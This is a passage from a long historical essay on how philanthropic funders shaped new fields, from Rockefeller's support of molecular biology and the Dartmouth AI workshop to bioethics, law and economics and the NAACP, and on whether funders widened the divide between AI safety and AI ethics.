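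Access Now had doubts when it joined the Partnership, writing that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that governments needed to back them with binding rules. It left in October 2020 after about a year. In its resignation letter, it complained that campaign groups had a shrinking role and that members' views were so far apart that their joint publications were of no use to it. It wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and saw no prospect of the Partnership agreeing to one. Lyons told VentureBeat that the Partnership worked closely with technology companies to change how they behaved.

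The group was always unlikely to support a ban, since several of its founding companies had sold facial recognition. But the resignation is weak evidence about relations between ethics and safety, because Access Now and the companies were arguing about whether to prohibit a technology already in use, and they could disagree about that without any reference to superintelligence. The Partnership carried on, and Finlay presented it in *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report* as an answer to people's need for community. It did give them a place to meet, but Access Now had joined for more than that.

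### Later programmes, and why some connections held

Later funders tried other ways of combining the two agendas, or at least their funding. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) partnered with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures to open a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. This was a considerable change from 2015, when the Future of Life Institute looked for projects that the NSF would probably reject. The programme brought a safety donor together with the main public funder of American computer science, but it funded technical work on dependable systems, which gave social scientists and civil-rights lawyers little reason to apply.

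AI2050, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropy launched in 2022 with $125 million over five years, is broader. Its list of hard problems includes both the control of very powerful AI and the question of who gets to take part in developing it. But it mainly supports individual researchers, and two fellows can work on entirely separate problems. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by Stuart Russell, has both agendas in its name and held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. A conference can introduce people, as the fairness conference did very successfully, but those people shared a subject and had a reason to submit a paper together the next year. One side can also dominate a joint conference, as the governance researcher told Bo and colleagues safety had done.

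The Leverhulme Centre went further than any of these because it paid salaries for years and let researchers choose their own problems. Someone hired to study justice could join a project on geopolitics with a colleague from the long-term programme without agreeing on how likely human extinction was. Members of the Partnership had other employers and their own policies to defend, so they could leave as soon as its work stopped being useful to them. The surveys and the interpretability research also went well because the task was narrow and the results were useful to both sides.

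Even so, the centre was one institution, and its network has changed since 2015. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *About the project* lists Imperial and Berkeley as partners but no longer lists Oxford, where Bostrom's institute closed in 2024. The original ten-year grant ended in October 2026, counting from the centre's opening. The founders had always meant to raise longer-term funding, and without it the people who moved between programmes would have to look for jobs in fields that still mostly hire separately.

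## How did earlier foundations shape new sciences such as molecular biology and AI itself?

Foundations were building new sciences decades before any donor funded AI safety or AI ethics. The best-documented case is molecular biology, which the Rockefeller Foundation supported from 1933 to 1951 under Warren Weaver, a mathematician with no training in biology. Weaver chose the people, the instruments and much of the subject, though he could not choose what the researchers would discover, and historians still disagree about how much his choices mattered. Rockefeller had less influence over the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. It helped pay for the workshop with a small grant, and the applicants decided nearly everything else. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded cognitive science from the mid-1970s.

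### How Rockefeller came to choose research

In the 1920s the Rockefeller boards tried hard not to judge research. Kohler's *The Management of Science* (1976) explains that critics had called the foundation a powerful vested interest in disguise, and its trustees did not want to seem to dictate the course of science. They gave money to strong universities and let committees of the National Research Council choose research fellows. Between 1913 and 1933 the boards spent $45 million on the natural and medical sciences, nearly all of it on buildings and endowments.

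Partly with this help, the universities grew so fast that by the mid-1920s the foundation could no longer influence all of academic science. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, John D. Rockefeller's chief counsel, merged the boards into a single foundation to concentrate on university research. He left the officer in charge of each division to work out what to support.

The natural sciences division could easily have taken up a different subject. An earlier programme on human genetics and race ended with the merger. Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist who became director in 1930, wanted to fund the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, but he resigned within a year. Max Mason, the foundation's president and a physicist, then turned to Weaver, an old colleague from the University of Wisconsin. Weaver believed that the long-term future of physics and chemistry lay in their application to biology,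 which suited Mason and the trustees.

### What Weaver funded

Weaver's first plan, in the autumn of 1932, covered psychology, the earth and atmosphere, the structure of matter and statistics as well as biology. Mason cut psychology and the smaller items in physical science, and the trustees ended the earth science grants in 1934. The Depression had reduced the foundation's income, and only the physics and chemistry of "vital processes" remained.

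At first Weaver ran this programme jointly with Alan Gregg, whose medical sciences division concentrated on psychiatry. They presented it to the trustees as part of a new "science of man". In a report of February 1934, Weaver asked whether people could learn enough about their own bodies to "rationalize human behavior", and whether genetics could advance far enough to breed "superior men". Kohler thinks the link with psychiatry protected Weaver's basic research when trustees were demanding useful results. One trustee wanted to spend much of the foundation's money on studying crime.

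Weaver relied on outside committees at first, but as he grew more confident he looked for applicants himself. He had also hoped to make large grants to institutions, but the financial crisis ruled those out, so he turned to project grants of about $6,700 a year, usually for three years. A typical project applied a technique from physics or chemistry to a biological problem, and often brought physical scientists and biologists together. Because each grant paid for a specific piece of work, Weaver could choose the work carefully and often influence it discreetly.

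By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects, which would have cost about $260,000 a year at that average rate. Sixteen were in biochemistry and biophysics, ten in physiology and embryology, seven in the study of hormones and nutrition, and six in genetics.

Instruments were central to the programme. Rockefeller funded The Svedberg, a chemist at Uppsala, to develop the ultracentrifuge for biochemistry. The machine spins a solution so fast that large molecules such as proteins separate by size. Rockefeller also paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States. In Copenhagen, Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh used radioactive isotopes, forms of an element that researchers can follow through a living body. William Astbury used X-rays to study the structure of large biological molecules.

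Few recipients of Weaver's biochemistry grants were biochemists in the usual academic sense, and the older leaders of American biochemistry were conspicuously absent. Weaver thought outsiders were doing the most promising work, so he funded chemists, physicists and physiologists. By the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists could use isotopes and ultracentrifuges, and many of them had come from the Rockefeller programme. This is the best evidence in Kohler's account that the grants changed a discipline.

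### What he left out

Weaver chose his grants much as an investor would. Nutrition already had money from government and drug companies, so in that field he supported only the biochemistry of vitamins. He kept his embryology program small because he did not expect the new physical methods to be useful there for some time.

Biophysics had the opposite problem from nutrition. It had few recognised posts, and able young physicists hesitated to enter it without the prospect of a permanent job. The field needed endowed professorships, laboratories and training for recruits, which the Rockefeller Foundation was unwilling to provide in 1938. The foundation turned down a clear opportunity to build a field and favoured established disciplines that would produce results sooner.

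In 1937 Fosdick, by then president, moved hormones, nutrition and sex research to Gregg's division. Weaver was rather relieved, since these subjects were no longer fashionable, and he used the change to argue for more organic chemistry. The next year he and Fosdick began to call the programme "molecular biology".

The trustees had heard objections to all this in 1934, when Fosdick asked outside experts for their opinions. Simon Flexner, who ran the separate Rockefeller Institute for medical research, warned that scientists would take up Weaver's subjects to get grants rather than out of interest in the problems. He also thought it odd for mathematicians and physicists to dominate research in biology, and denied that using their methods there was new. Henry Dakin, who had a private laboratory, wanted less planning and more "scientific opportunism". Fosdick kept the programme but acknowledged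 that a foundation's money gave it "power to establish trends and styles of intellectual endeavour".

In 1936, Weaver made only a moderate claim for the programme. He wrote that a considerable part of the money had produced more research without changing its nature, but that some of the work would not have happened otherwise. He named Linus Pauling's research at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) among the best examples. Weaver had chosen the grants, so he was not a neutral judge of what would have happened without them, though he could easily have claimed more.

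Government and industry were funding this kind of research on a larger scale by the 1950s, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Weaver planned the foundation's exit himself and urged it to turn to agriculture.

### Did the foundation's social aims shape the science?

In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), the most critical account of the programme, the historian Lily Kay argues that Rockefeller's officers supported a molecular approach to life because it fitted their hopes of controlling human behaviour. She drew on the archives of the foundation and Caltech, one of its main grantees. *The Meaning of Life* (2017), an opinion article in CounterPunch, reproduces a key piece of her evidence, in which Mason describes the aim of the foundation's work as "control through understanding". The social sciences would study social control, and the medical and natural sciences would study personal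 control.

Kay also points to the language around the Caltech grants. The *New York Times* reported that the money was for "the biological improvement of the race", and Robert Millikan, who led Caltech, spoke of winning a race for "human betterment". Kay argues that people in the 1930s understood that phrase as a reference to eugenics. She acknowledges that no written record shows that these goals directly motivated Pauling. She thinks the officers and scientists shared an outlook, so nobody had to give orders.

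Robert Sinsheimer, a biophysicist who joined Caltech in 1957, wrote an angry review, *Caltech's Visions?* (1993). He accepts that Rockefeller money made much of the research possible but calls the idea that the foundation manipulated these scientists "close to ludicrous". In a later reply to Kay, in Engineering & Science's *Letters*, he argues that the structure of nature and new tools determined the course of biology, and that researchers turned to molecules when isotopes, ultracentrifuges and X-ray methods made it possible to study them.

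A weakness in Sinsheimer's argument from tools is that Rockefeller had paid to develop some of those instruments and supply them to biologists, so the foundation was partly responsible for their arrival. Sinsheimer knew Pauling and other leading Caltech scientists well, but he came after Weaver's programme had ended and did not witness its early years.

Kay and Sinsheimer also disagree about how the molecular approach affected other areas of biology. Kay argues that it diverted support from important questions, such as how cells form organs and how species arise, which then went unsolved for decades. Sinsheimer replies that those fields were advancing so quickly by 1993 because of molecular methods. Both could be right, since a method can draw researchers away from a problem for years and later help to solve it.

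### A partnership between officers and scientists

Kohler used many of the same kinds of records, including memos, diaries and reports to trustees, but he found more mutual influence between Weaver and the scientists. Geneticists, embryologists and hormone researchers were already promoting the idea of bringing physics and chemistry into biology, so it was not Weaver's, and he funded people who wanted to move in roughly the direction he did. In a later book, *Partners in Science* (1991), Kohler adds that Weaver's main concern was helping individuals who worked across disciplines, more than solving particular problems.

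Kohler's chronology also limits Kay's argument. Weaver talked of breeding superior people when he most needed the trustees' support. Over the next four years he said less about usefulness, gave up sex research and hormones, and moved towards chemistry. The social aims therefore explain the programme's approval better than what it funded by 1938. Kay's answer is that the new biology treated life from the start as something to intervene in, whatever the officers said about it. Memos between officers cannot settle that question, and Kohler's article is explicitly about Weaver's role as a manager, not the research itself.

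### Was the money decisive?

Pnina Abir-Am, another historian, doubts that the Rockefeller Foundation was as important as either account implies. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) summarises the argument Abir-Am first made in 1982. The foundation moved techniques from physics into biology, which Abir-Am calls a form of colonisation, and was one of the steadiest sources of money between 1930 and 1960. But that does not mean it built the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. The Second World War had intervened, tying university research much more closely to the aims of governments.

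Four historians published replies. Edward Yoxen argued that the Rockefeller Foundation had organised its grants around selected problems and so changed what biologists accepted as an explanation. John Fuerst argued that physics had supplied biology with questions as well as tools. If they are right, the foundation's influence could have outlasted its funding, because later researchers would still have been working on the kinds of problems it preferred.

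García Deister extends Abir-Am's criticism with a famous result from 1961. François Jacob and Jacques Monod, working at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, proposed that a protein switches off a group of bacterial genes until the sugar lactose is present. Historians often describe this as the solution to one of the "fundamental problems" that the foundation had set out to fund. García Deister thinks they are projecting a later success back onto the 1930s. Abir-Am had similarly argued that a science's prizewinners and official spokespeople tend to give their field a tidy origin with heroes and ancestors.

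There is less disagreement about the early years. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* reports a common view among historians that the Rockefeller Foundation played "a vital role" in preparing the way for the field, and cites Kohler and Abir-Am on Weaver's commitment to interdisciplinary research. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* goes much further, claiming that the foundation rooted the field "almost singlehandedly." Philanthropy Roundtable is an association of donors, and its claim leaves out the biologists who already wanted this kind of research and the governments that later paid for it.

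Nobody has shown how long biologists would have taken to adopt the same instruments without Weaver. The instruments were useful enough that somebody would probably have paid for them eventually, but a ten-year delay could have changed who made the discoveries and where. Historians who date the field from the 1930s will also tend to give Rockefeller more credit than those who date it from the 1960s.

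### The workshop that named AI

In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer meeting on thinking machines. He and Claude Shannon, a founder of information theory, discussed the idea in June with Robert Morison, who directed the foundation's biological and medical research. Morison was very unsure whether money would be available for something so visionary, as Grace Solomonoff recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*.

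That September, McCarthy, Shannon, Marvin Minsky of Harvard and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM proposed a two-month study by ten people. It would test the conjecture that researchers could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The four expected a significant advance if the right people worked together for a summer.

The Rockefeller Archive Center records that McCarthy asked for $13,500. Weaver, by then a vice-president of the foundation, was lukewarm about the proposal and left the decision to Morison, who offered $7,500 for five weeks. Morison told McCarthy that the new field was "difficult to grasp very clearly". He was willing to make only "a modest gamble".

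McCarthy had chosen the name "artificial intelligence". He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a book, and Shannon wanted a modest title that did not mention intelligent machines. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so he decided to "nail the flag to the mast" when naming the workshop, as he recalls in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987).

Solomonoff also says that McCarthy chose the name to avoid "cybernetics", so that he would not have to either follow Norbert Wiener or argue with him. The Rockefeller Foundation had funded some of Wiener's cybernetics research in the 1940s, and now it paid for a meeting that helped establish the rival name. There is no sign that its officers meant to take sides.

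The grant influenced the meeting mainly through its size and timing. McCarthy remembered that the money came only in December, when most of the people he wanted already had summer plans. Several companies helped their own researchers attend. According to notes by Ray Solomonoff, a participant, the workshop ran for about eight weeks, but only he, Minsky and McCarthy stayed throughout. Three to about eight people attended the daily sessions.

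McCarthy wrote that there was "no real joint work". People already studying AI kept to their own approaches, and the others did not take up the subject. He did borrow an idea from Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw for how a program could process lists of symbols, and it contributed to his programming language Lisp in 1958. He thought the name "artificial intelligence" had mattered more than any direct result. When he and Minsky proposed an AI laboratory at MIT that year, they met with enthusiasm instead of "a blank stare".

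This was the high point of Rockefeller's support for computer science. The foundation had helped to launch the field, but military and corporate money drove it afterwards.

### Sloan and cognitive science

Cognitive science studies the mind by combining psychology, linguistics, computer science, philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience. The psychologist George Miller, one of its founders, calls it "a child of the 1950s" in *The cognitive revolution*. *Cognitive science* notes that many people date the field to a symposium at MIT on 11 September 1956, less than a month after the Dartmouth workshop ended. *What was/is “Cognitive Science” (CS)?* traces the name to the early 1960s.

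Miller and Jerome Bruner had opened a centre for cognitive science at Harvard in 1960. According to teaching notes from HBCSE, an Indian centre for science education, the Sloan Foundation's major funding came in the mid-1970s, and the field's journal published its first issue in 1977. In 1978, a committee reported to the foundation's advisers on the state of the field.

Some people suspected that the grants had created cognitive science. One speaker at an early conference denied that the field was just six disciplines looking for funding, but admitted that it did not quite exist yet. In *A Model Science* (1983), Miller described half a dozen disciplines "scrambling to establish ownership" of cognition.

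Researchers had a name, a centre and the ambition of uniting several disciplines before Sloan's programme began, so the stronger complaint, that the foundation imposed its own definition, does not fit the dates very well. Sloan's money may have given six rival disciplines a reason to present themselves as one field, and to argue over which of them should be central to it. Any agreement they reached on a definition did not last. Abrahamsen and Bechtel write in *History and core themes* that the understanding of what counts as cognitive has since become broader and more contentious.

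### What the officers could and could not decide

The size of a grant did not reliably indicate how much control the funder had. Rockefeller's $7,500 for Dartmouth was slightly more than a typical Weaver project received in a year, although prices had roughly doubled since the early 1930s. Weaver and his staff followed research in eight disciplines, sought out applicants and influenced their plans. Morison, by contrast, was responding to a proposal from people who had already chosen the question and the name, and had a good idea of whom to invite.

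Even Weaver could not make a field accept a name. He tried "vital processes", and the trustees urged him to use "experimental biology", before he and Fosdick settled on "molecular biology" five years into the programme. Newell and Simon, who brought one of the few working programs to Dartmouth, kept calling their research "complex information processing" instead of "artificial intelligence" for years afterwards.

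The officers were also poor at predicting results. Weaver had raised hopes of treatments for a wide range of disorders caused by faulty glands. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard's medical school and a Rockefeller trustee, warned in 1934 that there was little evidence for quick solutions. He expected knowledge to accumulate slowly and thought it might prove profoundly important after a few decades. Edsall was closer to the truth. George Beadle and Edward Tatum, both Rockefeller grantees, showed in the early 1940s how genes control chemical reactions in cells, and James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, two years after Weaver's programme ended.

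## How did funders shape bioethics, law and economics and other contested fields?

While Open Philanthropy was making its first large AI safety grants, its researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who had previously run MIRI, was studying how earlier donors had built new fields. He published his findings in April 2017 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. He chose cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016, and partly because good histories of them existed. In several, newcomers challenged an established profession for authority over a subject. They succeeded in medical ethics and in law, where foundations paid for many of their institutes and courses, and failed in nanotechnology. Historians also disagree about whether a foundation changed what a civil rights organisation worked on around 1930.

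Muehlhauser concluded that donors can often grow an academic field in the obvious ways, by paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships, research centres and open calls for proposals. He acknowledged that he only skimmed many of the more than 50 book-length histories he looked at, and that he studied bioethics much more closely than other fields. He probably also overestimated how often these methods work, because few people write histories of fields that never grew.

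### How doctors lost medical ethics

For decades Americans treated doctors as the authorities on medical ethics, and doctors mostly asked what a competent professional should do for the patient. From the 1960s, doctors faced questions that this approach did not answer. Surgeons began to transplant hearts, and hospitals had to decide which patients with failed kidneys would get dialysis. The public also learned that researchers at Tuskegee, Alabama, had left Black men with syphilis untreated to study the disease.

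European doctors had the same new treatments but kept their authority. Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics whom Muehlhauser quotes, blames the American Medical Association for the difference. From 1903 until the 1970s, the association let each doctor interpret its ethical principles privately, so it had no firm position to offer when judges and officials wanted one. The Dutch medical association, by contrast, negotiated the practice of euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, and Britain's National Health Service quietly restricted dialysis to younger patients, both without giving bioethicists a major part in the decision.

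In the United States, theologians and philosophers began to study these questions full time at centers funded by foundations. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the initial funding for the Hastings Center, which hired researchers, ran workshops and started what became the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser puts the early funding at $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Some of it may have been public, since the National Endowment for the Humanities also supported the field.

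When government commissions and courts needed advice on medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists at the new institutes had already written enough to count as the experts. Early staff of the Kennedy Institute wrote the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* and the Belmont Report, a statement of principles for research on human subjects.

The textbook had almost no competition. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, so publishers had no market for a book on it. By 1984, 84% of schools required such a course. Teachers used the textbook that already existed, and their students learned to reason from its four principles: respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice.

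Hospitals changed even faster, mainly under pressure from official bodies. In 1983 a survey of more than 400 larger hospitals found that 4.3% had ethics committees. A presidential commission published a model law for setting up such committees, and within two years 60% of hospitals had one. In 1988 the organisation that accredits American hospitals began requiring them to have a committee or its equivalent.

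Muehlhauser thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, though he could not be sure. He also thinks the donors were lucky to achieve so much. Baker's comparison with Europe suggests that the doctors' silence mattered at least as much as the grants, but it can't separate the two effects because American bioethicists benefited from both. The donors' choice of whom to fund probably also affected the answers bioethicists reached. Early bioethicists relied more on religious and moral duties than doctors did, and were more cautious about new treatments. Muehlhauser could not tell whether the donors wanted this or simply funded the people who applied.

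### Economics for lawyers and judges

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to work out what legal rules do and whether their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, joked that he got tenure for pointing out one such effect. If a bankruptcy court makes a lender wait two years for $100, the lender loses something even if it is eventually paid in full, because money today is worth more than the same sum later.

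Law and economics began at Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. One founder, Aaron Director, came there with Volker Fund money arranged by the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek. Steven Teles describes what followed in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), which Muehlhauser considered perhaps the most impressive history he read for the project.

Much of the early growth of law and economics was due to one organiser, Henry Manne. He ran courses lasting several weeks to teach economics to law professors, started the first law-school centre for the field, and raised money for fellowships that let economists take law degrees. Of the 33 fellows, 16 became academics. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of Manne's seminars, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas, who both later joined the Supreme Court. That figure measures attendance, not whether the seminars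 changed how judges ruled.

The John M. Olin Foundation learned about law and economics from Manne and became its largest funder. In the early 1980s it began paying for programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools wanted to keep up, and eight more opened Olin programmes or centres between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to the field between 1985 and 1989. Law professors were already accepting the subject by then, so Olin's main contribution was to establish it permanently at the schools that others imitated.

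Conservative donors did much worse with their first public-interest law firms, which sued on behalf of a cause instead of a paying client. The donors organised these firms by region, and the firms grew close to local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever government intervention helped their companies. In a 1980 report for the Scaife Foundation, Michael Horowitz explained the failure and advised donors to rely less on business, organise firms by subject, base most of the work near Washington and compete with liberals for able law students.

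Many foundations took the advice, and by the 1990s they had moved money from the activities Horowitz criticised to newer groups such as the Institute for Justice, which won important Supreme Court cases that the older firms had not. They also supported the Federalist Society, a network that conservative law students had started in the early 1980s because they felt out of place in mostly liberal law schools.

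Teles concludes that these donors succeeded by betting on several people and learning from the results. They were usually close to the people they funded and trusted their own judgment of them more than numerical measures. Open Philanthropy worked in much the same way, with its "hits-based giving" and its many personal ties to grantees. But Teles was explaining a success, and the same donors had also spent millions of dollars on the regional law firms. Only an unusually blunt report changed their minds.

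Other movements may also find the conservatives' success hard to copy. Muehlhauser suspected that free-market economics spread so widely mainly because it promised to benefit big business and rich individuals, who could afford to promote it. Companies also helped pay for the conservative legal movement, and seem to have given it more than they gave its liberal rivals.

### A field that stayed small

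Eric Drexler and other advocates of molecular nanotechnology had donors but never won over the scientists they needed. Since the mid-1980s they had predicted tiny machines, called assemblers, that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow by bonding atoms together one by one. The US government set up a large nanotechnology programme in the early 2000s, but it largely left Drexler out and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which is most of what people now call nanotechnology.

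Assemblers may be impossible or far too difficult to build, and Muehlhauser accepts that this could explain the whole failure. He also suspects that the advocates made things worse. They wrote for the public before doing much technical work, and they were dismissive of chemists, who could have joined them. Some chemists resented the publicity and wrongly believed that it had brought the advocates a lot of money.

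Muehlhauser found the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. According to a history by a supporter of cryonics, scientists who study the effects of cold on living tissue changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. The writer had an obvious interest in the dispute, and Muehlhauser was very unsure how much the opposition had held the field back. Donors sustained both fields for decades but could not get other scientists to take either field seriously.

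Muehlhauser knew this danger well, since Open Philanthropy had made a similar complaint about MIRI. But the foundation had given Stuart Russell its first big research grant before the study came out, so the history probably supported a policy the foundation had already chosen.

### Did the Garland Fund redirect the NAACP?

In bioethics and law and economics, donors mostly funded work that people had already chosen to do. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that donors can also take over an organisation's agenda, which she calls "movement capture". They may tie a grant to a new goal or use it to prioritise one of the organisation's existing goals over the others. She thinks the risk is greatest when a young or poorly funded organisation has few other donors.

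Her example is the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which in its early years campaigned mainly against lynching. It got an anti-lynching bill through the House of Representatives, though not the Senate, and in 1923 it persuaded the Supreme Court that a trial dominated by a mob is not fair. Most people now remember the NAACP for *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the court ruled against segregated public schools. Francis attributes this shift in focus to education to the American Fund for Public Service, or Garland Fund.

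Charles Garland, a Harvard student who objected to inherited wealth, first refused an inheritance of about $1 million, then agreed to give it to a fund for radical causes, which opened in 1922. Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, chose a board of socialists, trade unionists, liberals and a few communists. James Weldon Johnson, a leader of the NAACP, was its only Black member. In one of its first grants, the fund gave the NAACP $2,500 for the campaign against lynching. No foundation or individual had given the NAACP as much as $1,000 before.

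Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often it discussed four subjects. Racial violence was discussed most every year until 1931, after which discussion of education rose sharply. She connects this with the Garland Fund's decision in May 1929 to design projects itself. At first its directors had only answered applications, and Garland had told them never to use his money to control a group's policy. In 1924 Johnson had sent the fund five recommendations, with the fight against lynching first and a fair share of school money last. The fund's 1929 plan reversed that emphasis and gave the fight against lynching $10,000, the smallest item in a budget of about $300,000.

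Her evidence includes letters from March 1930 in which Morris Ernst, the fund's treasurer, complained that Walter White of the NAACP was taking too long to send a cheaper version of the plan. White offered to follow Ernst's wishes if Ernst explained them exactly, writing "I will give you what you want." When White sent the draft, he added that he had "no pride of authorship". The directors voted six to five to approve $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, segregated railway carriages, juries and housing.

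The legal historian John Fabian Witt (2022) replies in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* that the interest in schools came from the NAACP's own leaders. W.E.B. Du Bois, the most radical of them, asked the fund in 1924 to pay for a study of unequal schools in the South. Johnson argued the same year that better schools would help Black workers find a place in industry.

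Witt also sees the school campaign as a continuation of the fund's work for labour. The directors had spent years supporting strikes and unions, with little success, and employers could often exploit the hostility between White and Black workers. Johnson and Ernst told the other directors that until this changed, more money for unions would be "like pouring money down a sink". Through lawsuits, a small fund could influence much larger sums, because a victory could force Southern states to spend more of their taxes on Black children.

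Nathan Margold, the lawyer the NAACP hired with the grant, thought suing for equal spending would mean fighting thousands of cases, district by district. He proposed attacking compulsory segregation itself. If Black and White children attended the same schools, officials would find it harder to spend less on one group.

Two other scholars have moved towards Witt's account in a symposium on his 2025 book about the fund. In *The Radical Fund Behind Brown*, Adams (2025) rejects the common description of the school cases as a middle-class project that philanthropists paid for. In *Putting labor, civil rights, and civil liberties at the center*, Goluboff (2025) recalls using Margold's report in her earlier book as evidence that the NAACP cared relatively little about Black workers. She now calls her treatment of the fund "fleeting and piecemeal".

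Francis anticipated the argument that the NAACP was acting strategically, and she thinks it ignores how little freedom Black leaders had when they needed money from White donors. She also points out that the final grant excluded Du Bois's magazine, *The Crisis*, although Walter White had included it in his first draft. It would be odd for the fund to adopt Du Bois's idea but exclude his magazine.

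The minutes fit either account, since any board that has just received money for school lawsuits will discuss schools more. The letters are better evidence. They show White writing a plan to Ernst's specifications, and Johnson telling White privately that Ernst wanted the "legalistic" plans but that White "ought to make ours". But in the passages Francis quotes, White complains that Ernst's wishes are vague and never objects to schools as a subject. Johnson was one of the three members of the committee that designed the project, and he had already named school funding as the best place to start in a synopsis from June 1930.

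The fund didn't have a single agenda to impose, either. Witt (2025) reports in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* that five of the eleven votes went against the grant and that Baldwin was among the opponents. Witt once argued that the NAACP captured the fund, but he now describes a "mutual remaking", in which Black organisations learned about organising from the unions, and the unions learned how much damage their members' racism did. This doesn't explain why lynching dropped down the NAACP's agenda, which was Francis's question, though it may be true of the fund's wider circle. Witt also acknowledges that the fund's committees had almost complete control over grants in their subjects, which supports Francis's account of where the power lay.

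Francis overstates the fund's role when she writes that *Brown* would never have happened without it. After the stock market crash, barely $30,000 of the promised $100,000 arrived, and the NAACP's lawyers carried on for more than two decades with other money. The crash was also much of the reason the campaign narrowed to schools. In 1934 Charles Hamilton Houston, who ran the campaign, had $10,000 for cases on both schools and transport, decided it was too little for both, and chose schools. The grant probably moved education from the bottom of the NAACP's list of priorities to the top, but some NAACP leaders had put it on the list themselves.

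### What the donors added

The donors' part differed from case to case, and so did the help they had from outside:

| Case | What donors mainly did | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Selected a new group of experts and paid for their institutes | Medical scandals, new treatments, silence from doctors, government commissions |
| Law and economics | Amplified a subject that already had ideas and an organiser | Rivalry between law schools, many legal questions no economist had studied |
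| Molecular nanotechnology | Kept a small group going | Opposition from chemists, doubts about whether assemblers could work |
| NAACP and schools | Redirected a poor organisation towards one of its lesser concerns | The crash of 1929, which left money for only one campaign |

The size of the grants is a poor guide to their effect. By 2012 the John A. Hartford Foundation had spent $451 million on geriatrics. Muehlhauser has little doubt that this made the field grow much faster, but geriatrics already had journals and professional societies when the foundation took it up. The donors to bioethics spent far less, even allowing for inflation, but helped change who had authority over a whole subject. They could do so because doctors had left a gap that the government soon needed somebody to fill.

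A movement can also succeed without a few large donors in charge. Foundations gave many American environmental groups their first money in the 1960s and 1970s, but had very little to do with the roughly 12,000 local events of the first Earth Day in 1970. A senator was responsible for one of the movement's most useful laws, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. The main environmental groups had almost no part in creating it, but it became a powerful legal tool for them when judges interpreted its vague wording broadly.

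Redirection is harder to detect than growth, because researchers need evidence of what grantees wanted before they were funded. Francis had this evidence for the NAACP, whose board had kept minutes for almost 20 years before the large grant. Nobody could find such evidence for the Kennedy Institute, because it did not exist until its donor paid for it.

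## Did the funders cause the division, or fund one that already existed?

The founding grants probably widened an existing division between AI safety and AI ethics, mostly by helping the safety side grow and giving it its own jobs, training and meetings. The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody can observe how the two fields would have developed without the money. Differences of discipline, belief and employer also explain much of the separation.

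### What the claim means

Whether the funders caused the division depends on what would have happened if Musk, Open Philanthropy and the donors to the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative had spent their money on something else. There might be no division, the division might be narrower, or one side might be much smaller. Evidence for one of these outcomes can be useless for establishing the others. For example, a donor who doubled the number of safety researchers would have changed the balance between the fields, even if each researcher had as many colleagues in ethics as before.

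The figures on co-authorship start in 2020, so they cannot show whether the two sides worked together less after the grants than before. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition offers a better test. About eight of its 37 funded projects were below the cutoff until Open Philanthropy added money, and other applicants were still rejected. If grants drew people away from ethics, the narrow winners should now have fewer co-authors in that field than the narrow losers. However, the funders kept the rejected proposals confidential, and so few people were near the cutoff that only a very large effect would be visible.

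Without such a test, the best approach is to look for the ways in which money could have widened the gap:

| Route | How it could widen the division | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Researchers choose questions that a funder will pay for | People who change subject when they win or lose a grant |
| Vocabulary | Applicants adopt the funder's terms | Similar work under different names, with few citations between the two |
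| Recruitment | Donors and grantees find newcomers through people they know | Newcomers who would otherwise have joined the other side |
| Venues and jobs | Each side gets its own conferences, institutes and careers | Fewer joint papers after a separate venue opens |

### Topics and vocabulary

Money affects what researchers work on, though not always as critics expect. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on about 60 interviews with people in and around AI safety and effective altruism. A computer science professor said that if he spent more time on AI safety, "I would stop getting funding" and could support fewer students. Ordinary research funding was keeping him out of safety, and the safety donors were trying to remove that obstacle. A safety grant might have changed his subject, but it would have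 drawn him from mainstream computer science rather than from AI ethics.

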